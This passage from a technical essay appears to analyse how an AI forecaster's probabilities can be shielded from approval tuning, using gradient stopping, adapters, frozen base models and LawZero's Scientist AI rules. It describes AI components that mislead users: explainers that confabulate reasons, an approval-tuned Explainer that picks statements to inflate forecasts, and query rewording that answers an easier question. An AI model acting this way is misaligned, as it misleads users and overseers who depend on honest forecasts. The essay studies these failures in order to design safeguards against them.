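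Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and answer for correctness, and only the confidence figure for calibration, to keep the two goals from interfering. This gave an average ECE of 0.128 and an average accuracy of 60.8% across the five mathematics tests, compared with 0.258 and 57.3% without the separation. Both rewards still adjust the same weights, so the separation doesn't protect a forecast from other training as gradient blocking would.

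The method also wouldn't transfer directly to forecasting. It rewards the model for stating a figure close to a target, measured by absolute difference. The target combines whether the reply is correct with the share of correct replies among eight attempts at the same question. When every attempt assesses the same fixed statement, they all share one outcome, so the target is 1 or 0 and the reward becomes the linear score again.

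Lee and Lee have the model state a second figure, its confidence in its reasoning, and penalise it when the answer is wrong or when the two figures disagree. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE to 0.18 on mathematics and 0.16 elsewhere, with almost no loss of accuracy. But their reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating about 63%. Some of the gain may therefore come from a bias towards stating lower confidence, which helps as long as the model would otherwise be overconfident.

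### The case for one network, and its weak point

A good reason to prefer these repairs to a separate predictor is that post-training makes models better at many tasks, and forecasts from a shared network can benefit. In Lee and Lee's experiments, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics from 41% to 57%. A forecaster that relied on an untouched base model would miss such gains.

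A shared network may also estimate its own reliability better than a separate one can. Damani and colleagues compared their method with a second copy of the network, trained only to predict whether the first copy's answers were right. The shared model had the lower calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, at 0.03 against 0.07. On unfamiliar datasets the figures were 0.21 and 0.24, and after training on mathematics they were 0.25 and 0.33. The researchers suggest that the shared model can use the internal representations that produced its answer. The second copy also doubles the computation. On the mathematics problems themselves, however, the second copy was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

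Explanations are perhaps the most attractive reason to keep the weights shared. When one network both computes the forecast for drug X and explains it, the explanation can draw on the computation that produced the number. A separate explanation layer has to infer from the outside why the predictor gave 0.70. Sharing weights makes an accurate explanation easier to produce but doesn't guarantee one, since the network can still give plausible reasons that had no influence on its forecast.

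Proper scoring, temperature scaling and Xiao's fine-tuning all need known outcomes, which limits the questions they can use. Raters don't need an outcome to judge a reply about a drug decision due in 2035, or about whether a failed drug would have succeeded at a lower dose, and the resulting updates still change the weights the predictor shares.

Suppose that raters slightly prefer confident forecasts, which adds k·q to the reward for a stated forecast of q. On a statement that has resolved, with the Brier score also in force, the expected reward is highest at

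q = p + k/2,

up to a maximum of 1. With k at 0.2, a forecast that should be 0.70 becomes 0.80. On a statement with no outcome, only k·q remains, and the best forecast is 1.00 however small k is, unless a KL penalty holds it back. A developer could measure the first error and correct it. The second would not appear in any calibration test, because there is nothing to test it against.

The developer has to hope that calibration learned on resolved statements carries over to unresolved ones. In the experiments with a Brier term it carried over only partly, even though both sets of questions had definite answers and none of the experiments also rewarded the model for pleasing people. Some of the unresolved statements will eventually resolve, but by the time anyone can check a forecast about 2035, the developer will probably have tuned the network for approval many more times.

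## Separating the predictor's weights from the approval-tuned layers

A developer can protect a forecast from approval tuning by not letting the tuning change any weight used to compute it. This works even for a forecast that nobody can check yet, such as one about 2035.

The predictor's forecast depends on the text it reads and on its weights. If approval tuning changes none of these weights, and the predictor reads nothing that the tuned layers produce, the same text gives the same forecast however long the tuning lasts. This holds for every statement, whether or not anyone knows if it is true.

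### Where the approval gradient goes

The table lists four designs, from the strictest to the loosest.

| Design | Weights that approval tuning changes | Forecast for the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen predictor with a separate explainer | The explainer's | Unchanged |
| Explainer that reads the predictor's internal states through stopped gradients | The explainer's | Unchanged if the block covers every layer |
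| Adapter that the system switches off for forecasts | The adapter's | Unchanged while the adapter is off |
| Separate output heads on a trainable shared trunk | The explanation head's and the trunk's | Can change |

In the strictest design, the developer trains the predictor, freezes it, and then trains a second network as the explanation layer. The second network receives the statement about drug X, the forecast of 0.70 and perhaps the evidence given to the predictor. Approval training updates only the second network's weights, so raters' preferences cannot change the predictor's weights.

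The second design also gives the explainer access to the predictor's internal states, so it has less to infer. In a transformer, the network behind most language models, each piece of text produces "keys" and "values" at every layer, and the keys help determine how much of each value other pieces take in. The explainer can read the predictor's keys and values in the same way. With ordinary training, the approval gradient would flow back through these keys and values into the predictor's weights.

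A stop-gradient operator, written sg, prevents this. It leaves the number unchanged, so sg(K) = K, but its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, the approval gradient on the predictor's weights θ is a sum over layers of terms such as

(∂L/∂sg(K)) · (∂sg(K)/∂K) · (∂K/∂θ),

with a matching term for the values. The middle factor is zero, so every term is zero. *FineART* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot system with this structure, derives the same result. If the developer forgets the operator at one layer, that layer's term survives and can also change the weights of the layers below it.

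The predictor must also never attend to the explainer's states, though the explainer attends to the predictor's. A weight with zero gradient can still change, because many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. The developer should therefore exclude the predictor's weights from the list of weights that the approval-tuning program updates.

An adapter achieves the same separation with much less memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The system computes forecasts with W and explanations with W + BA, and approval tuning changes only A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter adds 131,072, or less than 1%.

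The guarantee depends on the adapter being off for the whole computation. Language-model software often stores the keys and values for a prompt to avoid computing them twice. If the system processes the question with the adapter on and then reuses the stored keys and values for the forecast, approval tuning can affect the forecast even though W hasn't changed.

Separate heads guarantee much less. A head is a small final layer that turns the internal state into one kind of output, and the trunk is the rest of the network. Even if approval tuning never changes the forecast head, it changes the trunk that feeds it. In the earlier toy network, we can treat the fixed factor of 0.85 as the forecast head and the shared weight w as the trunk. The forecast rose from 0.70 to 0.78 even though the head stayed the same. Freezing the trunk, or stopping the explanation head's gradient before it reaches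 the trunk, would restore the guarantee.

### Knowledge insulation in robots

Robot developers already block gradients for a similar reason. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) took a model pretrained on images and text and attached a new network that outputs movements. Letting the new network's gradient into the pretrained model made robots worse at following instructions. One robot trained this way was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead.

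Blocking the gradient improved instruction-following, but mixing ordinary image-and-text data into the training also improved it, enough that a version without the block could follow instructions well. A predictor that shares its weights might similarly stay calibrated if the developer kept training it on resolved statements, but this would not guarantee its calibration on unresolved ones.

The researchers also tried freezing the pretrained model completely, but performance was 0% because its internal states contained too little information to control a robot. They conclude that blocking gradients makes sense only if the pretrained model is also trained to predict actions directly. *LabVLA* (2026), a paper on robots for scientific laboratories, uses the same combination and reports that training the pretrained model on the new network's loss made its representations less reliable.

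A predictor can keep learning when the explainer's gradient is blocked, because it has its own training signal, the accuracy of its forecasts. It's less clear that its internal states would contain everything an explainer needs. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much blocking the gradient hurts the new network. They independently varied whether the new network's gradient could enter the pretrained model and whether that model also learned to predict the same movements as tokens. The table gives the average progress along the route in simulated driving.

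| Training order | Pretrained model learns movement tokens | Gradient blocked | Gradient allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks together | Yes | 0.600 | 0.703 |
| Both networks together | No | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Pretrained model first | Yes | 0.648 | 0.646 |
| Pretrained model first | No | 0.555 | 0.587 |

Blocking the gradient hurt performance substantially when both networks trained together from the start. Adding an explainer to a finished predictor is more like the setups in the last two rows, where blocking did little or no harm. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences may be noise. Blocking the gradient didn't consistently improve or worsen the short rationales that the driving models wrote for their decisions.

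The robot studies didn't measure calibration. They provide more evidence about how well the new component might work than about the predictor, whose weights receive no gradient from the new component when gradients are blocked correctly.

### A test for identical forecasts

A developer can check the separation directly by recording the predictor's forecasts on a fixed set of statements before approval tuning, then having the finished system forecast the same statements. The two sets of forecasts must be identical, apart from numerical noise. The test can include statements about 2035 because it doesn't require knowing whether they came true.

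Numerical noise arises because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order may depend on the hardware and on how many questions the system processes at once. The developer can set a tolerance by running the untouched predictor several times under different conditions and recording the largest difference. Comparing log-odds is better than comparing probabilities, since a move from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the probability by only 0.009 but the log-odds by 2.3.

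The test should give the predictor exact statements rather than users' questions. Otherwise, a change in the query-interpretation layer could alter the statement and make the predictor appear to have changed. If the forecast is a share of repeated samples, the developer also has to fix the random numbers used for sampling. With 50 fresh samples, a true share of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.065, which could easily hide a real change in the predictor.

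Comparing the predictor's stored weights before and after tuning is a useful second check. If they match exactly, the weights on their own will produce the same forecasts as before for every possible statement, not just those in the test. But this comparison would miss an adapter left switched on, which would show up in the forecasts.

If the predictor keeps learning from resolved statements during approval tuning, its forecasts should change. The developer then needs a second copy of the predictor, trained on the same statements in the same order but without the explainer. The two copies should give the same forecasts, although small rounding differences can grow over a long training run.

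Several ordinary engineering steps can make a system that passed this test fail it later:

- **Merging the adapter.** Developers often replace W with W + BA to avoid computing the extra product each time. The system then has no untouched W to switch back to, so forecasts use the approval-tuned weights as well.
- **Distilling the system.** A developer may train one smaller network to imitate both the forecasts and the explanations. The new network's forecasts are only approximations of the old ones, and they come from weights that also write explanations. Distilling the predictor into its own small network would keep the separation, but the developer would have to measure its calibration again.
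- **Training everything together later.** A final round of tuning may unfreeze the predictor or remove the stop-gradient operators. Developers do change such settings between stages. Hancock and colleagues note that MolmoAct2, a robot model, routes its gradients differently in broad post-training and in later fine-tuning for a particular robot.

The developer should therefore run the test on the system that users will receive, and repeat it after every update. Storing the weights at lower precision will also change the forecasts, even without a leak, so the developer should compare a system stored this way with the untuned predictor at the same precision.

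### Correcting a tuned model with its base model

Passing the test shows that tuning did not change the forecasts, but separating the weights is worthwhile only if the untuned forecasts are better than the tuned ones. Three methods published in 2026 provide indirect evidence that they are, because they use a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the post-trained model to answer a question, then passes the question and answer through the base model. It takes the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence in that answer. The confidence therefore comes from weights that post-training never changed. The method can be used without knowing the correct answers. The table gives the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B, with temperature scaling on known answers for comparison.

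| Dataset | Post-trained model's confidence | Base model's confidence | Temperature fitted to known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

The base model's confidence was better calibrated on every dataset. Using it cut the average ECE across all three model families by 55.65%. But three of its calibration errors in the table are still large, and a temperature fitted to known answers did much better on those datasets. Averaging over tokens can inflate confidence, which may explain part of the remaining error.

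A second version of BaseCal avoids running the base model for each answer. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal states to those of the base model, then applies the base model's output layer. Its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the full base model. This suggests that post-training leaves much of the information needed for calibration in the network. However, this version depends on internal states that approval tuning can change, so its forecasts may change too, and the map may stop working after further tuning.

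The other two methods fit a temperature to the post-trained model, using the base model's probabilities on unlabelled questions as a guide. This is a problem when the two models disagree. If post-training has taught the model to answer a question that the base model gets wrong, the base model will give the correct answer a low probability, and copying that probability would make the post-trained model underconfident. An earlier method, DACA, therefore used only the questions on which the models agreed.

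In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and post-trained models layer by layer. When the models agreed, their predictions stayed close through most of the network, but the post-trained model ended with higher confidence. The researchers call this confidence drift. When the models disagreed, their predictions separated sharply at an intermediate layer, which the researchers call process drift.

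Dual-Align matches the tuned model's final probabilities to the base model's where confidence drift dominates. Where process drift dominates, it matches how each model's support for its chosen answer is spread across the layers after the separation. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 1.5% for a temperature fitted to known answers. Dual-Align needs the base model only to find its temperature.

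Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, give each disagreement a weight instead of discarding it. The main part of the weight is

(base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer) / (base model's highest probability for any answer).

If the base model gives 0.50 to its own favourite answer and 0.40 to the post-trained model's answer, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.80. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the ratio is only about 0.06, so an answer that sharply contradicts the base model has little influence. The method multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other pretrained models.

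The median disagreement rate was 28.9% on medical exam questions and 46.7% on mathematics problems. SupportCal's average ECE was lower than DACA's, at 5.07 versus 6.65 percentage points on the medical questions and 5.70 versus 7.79 on the mathematics problems.

These results are a good reason to keep an untouched base model, but they are weaker evidence for using one as a forecaster, because the questions had known answers and didn't concern future events. Dual-Align and SupportCal produce only a single temperature, which can't correct a shift towards pleasing answers. The developer also has to fit that temperature again after each round of tuning.

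### When the base model does poorly

Using the base model's confidence can fail badly when the post-trained model reasons at length. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this approach on five Qwen3 models and five datasets of mathematics and factual questions. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, and they scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. The table gives the range of averages across the five models.

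| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, answer only | 0.41–0.66 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Base model, reasoning and answer | 0.22–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Agreement among 100 samples from the post-trained model | 0.08–0.14 | 0.81–0.85 |

Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are unlike the base model's training text, so the model's token probabilities are a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. This may explain why, in the second row, the base model tended to give wrong replies higher confidence than right ones.

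The first row probably has a different explanation, which is that the base models hadn't done the working that led to the answers. On GSM8K, the post-trained models answered about 91% of the questions correctly, yet the calibration error without the reasoning was 0.81. Overconfidence couldn't produce an error that large, so the base models must have given very low probabilities to answers that were mostly correct. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also doesn't predict calibration when a model can't tell in advance what answer it will reach.

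Tan, Yang and colleagues tested mainly short factual answers and list complex reasoning as an open question, so the two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that an untouched predictor may work well when it assesses a short statement directly. A developer should not expect it to give a calibrated probability after reading pages of reasoning from a post-trained model, at least without training on such material.

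### Explanations with invented reasons

Separating the weights makes it easier for an explanation to be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the explainer has learned from its own training that liver problems have delayed similar drugs. It may write that the forecast for drug X reflects the risk of liver problems, even if that risk had no effect on the forecast. Raters can't see what influenced the predictor, so they may well prefer this explanation.

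Access to internal states doesn't necessarily prevent this. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested models that describe another model's internal states in words. On six kinds of factual question, one trained explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on average, and the same Llama model matched that score when it saw only the original text. In another test, where the explainer and target had learned different facts, explainers often answered from their own knowledge instead of the target's.

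Explainers also invent details when human approval is not part of their reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied explainers trained to describe a frozen model's internal state well enough for another network to reconstruct it. As reconstruction improved during training, unsupported claims became more common. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other names.

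In four such explainers that Anthropic has released, between 76% and 93% of the claims either had no support in the source text or contradicted it, so a user who read the explanations as lists of facts would be badly misled. The explanations were still informative, since a reader model that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. The share of false claims about the model itself may also be lower, because a claim could describe the internal state correctly without appearing in the source text.

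Better training can make a separate explainer much more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint to see whether the model's answer changed. They kept this model fixed and trained separate explainers to predict whether its answer would change.

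| Explainer | Predictions that were entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% |

A copy of the predictor therefore seems to be the best starting point for its explainer. The last row also weakens the case for sharing weights. Qwen3-8B had all the weights that produced its answers, yet without special training it predicted that removing the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually mattered in about half. In a related task, describing what a model's internal features represent, training only an adapter worked about as well (76.0 out of 100) as training the whole explainer (76.2).

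The same method would suit a forecaster. A developer could delete the liver findings from the evidence on drug X, run the predictor again and record how far the forecast moved. The developer could then train the explainer to predict such changes, rewarding it for accuracy as well as clear writing. Freezing the predictor helps because the recorded changes remain valid throughout the explainer's training. If the two shared weights, training the explainer could also change the behaviour it is meant to describe.

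### Computation and lost abilities

At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight predictor takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, and a separate explainer of the same size takes up another 16. An adapter avoids most of the extra memory use, but the system still has to read the prompt once with the adapter off and again with it on. Stopping gradients adds no computation in itself. Driess and colleagues report about 20% more computation during training, but they attribute this to training on two representations of each movement.

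To separate the two, the developer only needs to keep human approval out of the predictor's training. Dropping all post-training could be a bigger problem, because the predictor would lose its other benefits. The developer can train the predictor on resolved forecasting questions with a proper scoring rule, then freeze its weights. Rewarding it for correct answers would be riskier, because that can make it overconfident even without human raters.

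The predictor would still lack anything that only raters could have taught it, such as which popular beliefs are false. A post-trained model might supply some of this knowledge by proposing answers for the predictor to assess, as in BaseCal, provided the predictor can assess a short statement without the reasoning behind it.

A frozen predictor also goes out of date. When the developer retrains it on newer data, an explainer that reads its internal states will probably need retraining too, and the developer has to record new reference forecasts before approval tuning starts again.

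## Ways approval can reach the forecast when the weights are separate

A predictor whose weights don't change gives the same forecast for the same input. But in a working system, other components write that input, a developer decides which version of the predictor to release, and the user may see the forecast as a sentence instead of a number. Approval can influence each of these steps without changing the predictor's weights.

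LawZero's Scientist AI is a useful design to examine because its rules specify which signals may reach the predictor.

### The Scientist AI's components and rules

Bengio and colleagues train their Predictor on a fixed set of records that separates facts from claims. A laboratory measurement enters as a fact, while a press release promising that drug X will be approved enters only as the fact that the company made this promise on a certain date. The Predictor then has to estimate how likely the approval is. The training loss is lowest when the Predictor's output equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability given by applying Bayes' rule to the prior and the records.

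A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as "The agency's outside advisers will vote for approval." The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and how likely the answer is if the statement is true and if it is false. The system averages the results. It can also query the Predictor directly, which is faster. The intermediate statements can be shown to the user as an explanation, so the Explainer serves partly as an explanation layer, but its statements also affect the forecast.

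Ordinary code called the Scaffold runs these components and determines what to release. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for how much the release would raise the risk of harms the designers have listed. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a listed harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

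Requirement 3.36 forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. A user's satisfaction is one such consequence, so the rule forbids tuning the Predictor on approval. The rule covers choosing between checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) as well as the training objective.

Requirement 3.28 covers forecasts that affect the events they describe. Suppose a published forecast q for drug X attracts investors who pay for another trial, so that the drug's chance of approval becomes 0.4 + 0.5q. A forecast of 0.70 would be too low, because it would raise the chance to 0.75. Only a forecast of 0.80 would equal the resulting chance. The Predictor therefore has to learn what would happen if the system released a given number. But when training simulates these effects, no signal may flow back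 through the released forecast into the Predictor.

Without such a rule, the Predictor could lower its loss by making forecasts that push events towards certainty. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21 at a probability of 0.70 but only 0.0475 at 0.95.

Bengio and colleagues also choose to start the Predictor from random weights instead of a pretrained language model, although they would accept experiments that start from one as evidence about their approach. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that the reason for this choice is that a random network has no coherent goals. Starting from random weights also avoids habits that a language model may have picked up from text written to please or persuade.

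Fornasiere and colleagues don't specify whether the Explainer and the Predictor share weights. They mention a "separation between the two systems", which suggests two networks but doesn't confirm it. If the two did share weights, tuning the Explainer for approval could change the Predictor directly, unless the developer stopped the gradients.

LawZero's guarantees are conditional. The accuracy results hold in the limit of enough data and computation. The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor to the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both the share and the product are small, but neither number can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)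 calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it would not rule out drug forecasts that are a few points too optimistic.

### Intermediate statements that change the answer

Suppose the Explainer can approach the question about drug X through either of two statements, and the Predictor gives these probabilities:

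| Intermediate statement | Chance it is true | Chance of approval if true | Chance of approval if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside advisers will vote for approval | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The company will submit new liver data | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first statement leads to a forecast of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The second leads to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44.

A coherent predictor, whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, could not give both sets of numbers. The law of total probability requires that, for every statement z,

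P(approval) = P(z) × P(approval if z) + P(not z) × P(approval if not z).

If the Predictor were coherent, the average would be the same whichever statement the Explainer picked. With the incoherent predictor in the table, the choice changes the average by 26 percentage points. If users like hearing that the drug will probably succeed, an approval-tuned Explainer can learn to mention the advisers and not the liver data, while all six of the Predictor's numbers stay the same.

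Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral, and that misleading arguments from the other component do no harm if a neutral estimator evaluates them. The example shows that neutrality is not enough. The Predictor in the table favours neither answer, but its incoherence lets the Explainer choose between them.

LawZero's training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, which should make the Predictor more coherent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured how coherent models are without this training. He tested seven current language models on questions whose answers depended on a hidden factor the model had to infer, such as whether a news source was careful, given its track record. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of the answer, the probability of each possible state of the hidden factor, and the probability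 of the answer given each state. He then compared the direct answer with the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each state.

The table gives the gap between the two in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last two columns give each method's average distance from the true probability, also in log-odds.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error of direct answer | Error of average over states |
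|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap is what remains after accounting for the effect of rewording the questions. Potash calculated it on a subset of the questions and in a way that gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. The estimates are rather uncertain, and only those for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are clearly above zero.

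The two best models were coherent to within 2 percentage points on average. But the models did best when the prompt stated every probability and the task was just calculation. The largest gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words. Those conditions are closer to forecasting a drug approval. The persistent gap varied in size and direction from question to question, so a fixed correction would not remove it. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help either. GPT and Opus used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900.

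These averages probably understate the risk from a tuned Explainer, because Potash chose the hidden factors without regard to the answers they would produce, while an Explainer can search for statements that produce favourable answers. As a rough illustration, suppose the forecasts from different intermediate statements are normally distributed in log-odds around a forecast of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.3, close to the persistent gaps of the less coherent models. If the Explainer picks the most favourable of ten statements, the forecast rises to 0.79 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.08, it rises only to 0.73.

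Approval can affect even a coherent Predictor's forecast if the system samples instead of calculating the full average. Suppose the system decides at random, using the Predictor's probability of 0.5, whether the advisers vote for approval. Each draw gives a forecast of either 0.8 or 0.6, and many draws average 0.70. If the system makes two draws and shows the user the higher, more pleasing forecast, the average rises to 0.75. The developer should fix the number of draws in advance and use all of them.

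The main safeguard is to split the Explainer's two jobs between separate components. One proposes intermediate statements and is trained only for the accuracy of the resulting forecasts on resolved questions. The other, the only one tuned on approval, writes for the user after the forecast is final. Requirement 3.36 arguably implies this split already, because Bengio and colleagues normally count the average over the Explainer's statements as part of the Predictor's output. But the requirement mentions only the Predictor, so a developer could read it more narrowly.

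The system can also compare the direct answer with the average for each forecast and flag large gaps. This check needs no known outcome, so it works for forecasts about 2035. In every model that Potash tested, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had about two to five times the error of those with a gap below 0.1. Part of this relationship is automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the size of the gap can't be used to tell which one is wrong. When the gap was above 0.5, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. A flagged forecast should therefore lead to further checks or to no answer, and the user-facing layer should not choose between the two numbers.

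### A good answer to an easier question

The query-interpretation layer can mislead a user even if the Predictor is perfectly calibrated and coherent. Someone who asks, "Is the new migraine drug going to make it?" probably wants to know whether doctors will soon be able to prescribe it. The layer could turn this into "The agency will accept the application for review by 30 June 2027," which might have a probability of 0.95. If the event the user had in mind has a probability of 0.70, the reply is 25 percentage points too high. This error doesn't appear in the Predictor's calibration record, which covers only the exact statements it was given.

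Approval tuning can encourage this substitution. Raters may prefer definite replies to hesitant ones, and good news to bad. A rater who sees the question and the reply together may not notice that they concern different events. Even without access to the Predictor's weights, the layer can learn which kinds of statement tend to produce forecasts that people like.

Smaller changes in wording can matter too. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For 160 passages with three possible labels each, they asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times the variation from repeating the same question. An error of that size could mean probabilities of 0.73 for "the agency will approve drug X" and 0.33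 for "the agency will not approve drug X". The second figure implies a 0.67 chance of approval, so a layer that chose between the two forms could shift the forecast by 6 points. First-token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, were much less coherent, with an average error of 0.293. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation.

LawZero addresses ambiguity with what Bengio and colleagues call semantic coverage. A Predictor with this property doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a question, and its probability reflects any remaining doubt about the meaning. For example, if there is a 60% chance that the user means approval by June 2027, which has probability 0.70, and a 40% chance that the user means approval at any time, which has probability 0.90, the combined forecast is 0.78. Semantic coverage can't help if the query-interpretation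 layer has already replaced the user's words with an exact statement, because that removes the ambiguity before the question reaches the Predictor.

The meaning of statements may also shift inside the Predictor. When asked in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the project might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meaning of an unobserved statement drifts during training. He has arguments against this but can't completely rule it out, and he suggests checking the meanings against those of a normal language model. That model should not have been tuned for approval, or the check could reproduce the readings that raters prefer.

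As a simple safeguard, the layer writes the exact statement and the user confirms or corrects it before the Predictor runs. Approval is a useful signal at this point because the forecast can't yet sway the user. The developer can train the layer on these confirmations but should not train it on ratings that users give after they see the answer.

Some users will confirm a statement without reading it carefully, so the developer also needs to check that forecasts for related statements are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares forecasts for an event and its negation, for paraphrases, and for quantities that can only rise or only fall over time. For example, the probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they won't must sum to 1.

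*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) offers a way to judge how serious a violation is. Approval by June implies approval by December, so June's probability p should not exceed December's probability q. When it does, the size of the violation is

(p − q) / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + c),

where c is a small constant. Leaving c out, forecasts of 0.60 for June and 0.50 for December give 0.14, while 0.12 and 0.02 give 0.28. The same difference of 10 points counts for more near zero, where it is a larger change in the odds. These checks can catch a layer that profits from inconsistent wording. They can't catch one that asks a different question and gets a perfectly consistent answer, so somebody still has to compare the exact statement with the original words.

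### Choosing versions and reusing reactions

Approval can also affect the forecasts when a developer chooses between predictors. Two versions might have the same Brier score on resolved statements but differ in their forecasts for 2035. If the developer shows each version to half of the users and keeps the one with the higher ratings, the developer has selected forecasts by approval, even though neither version was trained on it.

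The effect can build up over repeated releases. Each month, a developer might make two candidates from the current version and release the one users prefer. Suppose the candidates' log-odds on unresolved drug approvals differ from the current version's by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. If users always prefer the more optimistic candidate, each release adds 0.056 on average. After twelve releases the total is 0.68, enough to turn a forecast of 0.70 into 0.82. Real users will be less consistent, and scoring resolved statements would catch some of this drift. But the developer couldn't detect it in long-range forecasts, because their outcomes aren't known yet.

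The same problem arises if a developer uses user satisfaction to choose settings such as the sampling temperature, the number of intermediate statements, or the risk level above which the Scaffold withholds an answer. Changing the risk level doesn't alter the forecasts, but it changes which ones users see. If the change hides more bad news than good, users will get an overly optimistic impression.

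LawZero's rules block most of this. Checkpoint selection may use only measurements on the fixed dataset, so user ratings are excluded, as is even accuracy measured after deployment. Under Requirement 5.19, the Scaffold must make its choices by explicit, audited criteria. Its examples include calibration and fixed test suites but not user satisfaction. But the list is not exhaustive, so a developer could add "user satisfaction" to the criteria and audit it. A stricter rule would ban the use of satisfaction in any choice that affects which forecasts the system produces or releases.

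User reactions can also return as training data. LawZero doesn't let the consequences of deployment feed back into the current training run, but it allows them into a later, larger dataset as ordinary records. A user's comment that a forecast was "spot on" would then be treated as something the user wrote, not as evidence that the forecast was correct. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on which records the developer keeps.

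For example, a predictor might give a forecast of 0.70 to each of 100 statements, all of which would be good news for the user, and 70 come true. The developer keeps only the conversations that users rated highly, which are 90% of those where the statement came true and 50% of those where it did not. That leaves 63 true statements and 15 false ones. A new predictor trained on these records with log loss would learn a frequency of 81%, even though log loss is a proper scoring rule and the training includes no reward for approval. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody selects the data adversarially, but a developer could create this bias while only trying to remove poor conversations.

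Copies of the system's own forecasts are another hazard. If users who liked the 0.70 forecast repeat it online, a later predictor may treat their posts as independent evidence. Counting the original evidence twice would raise the forecast to 0.845.

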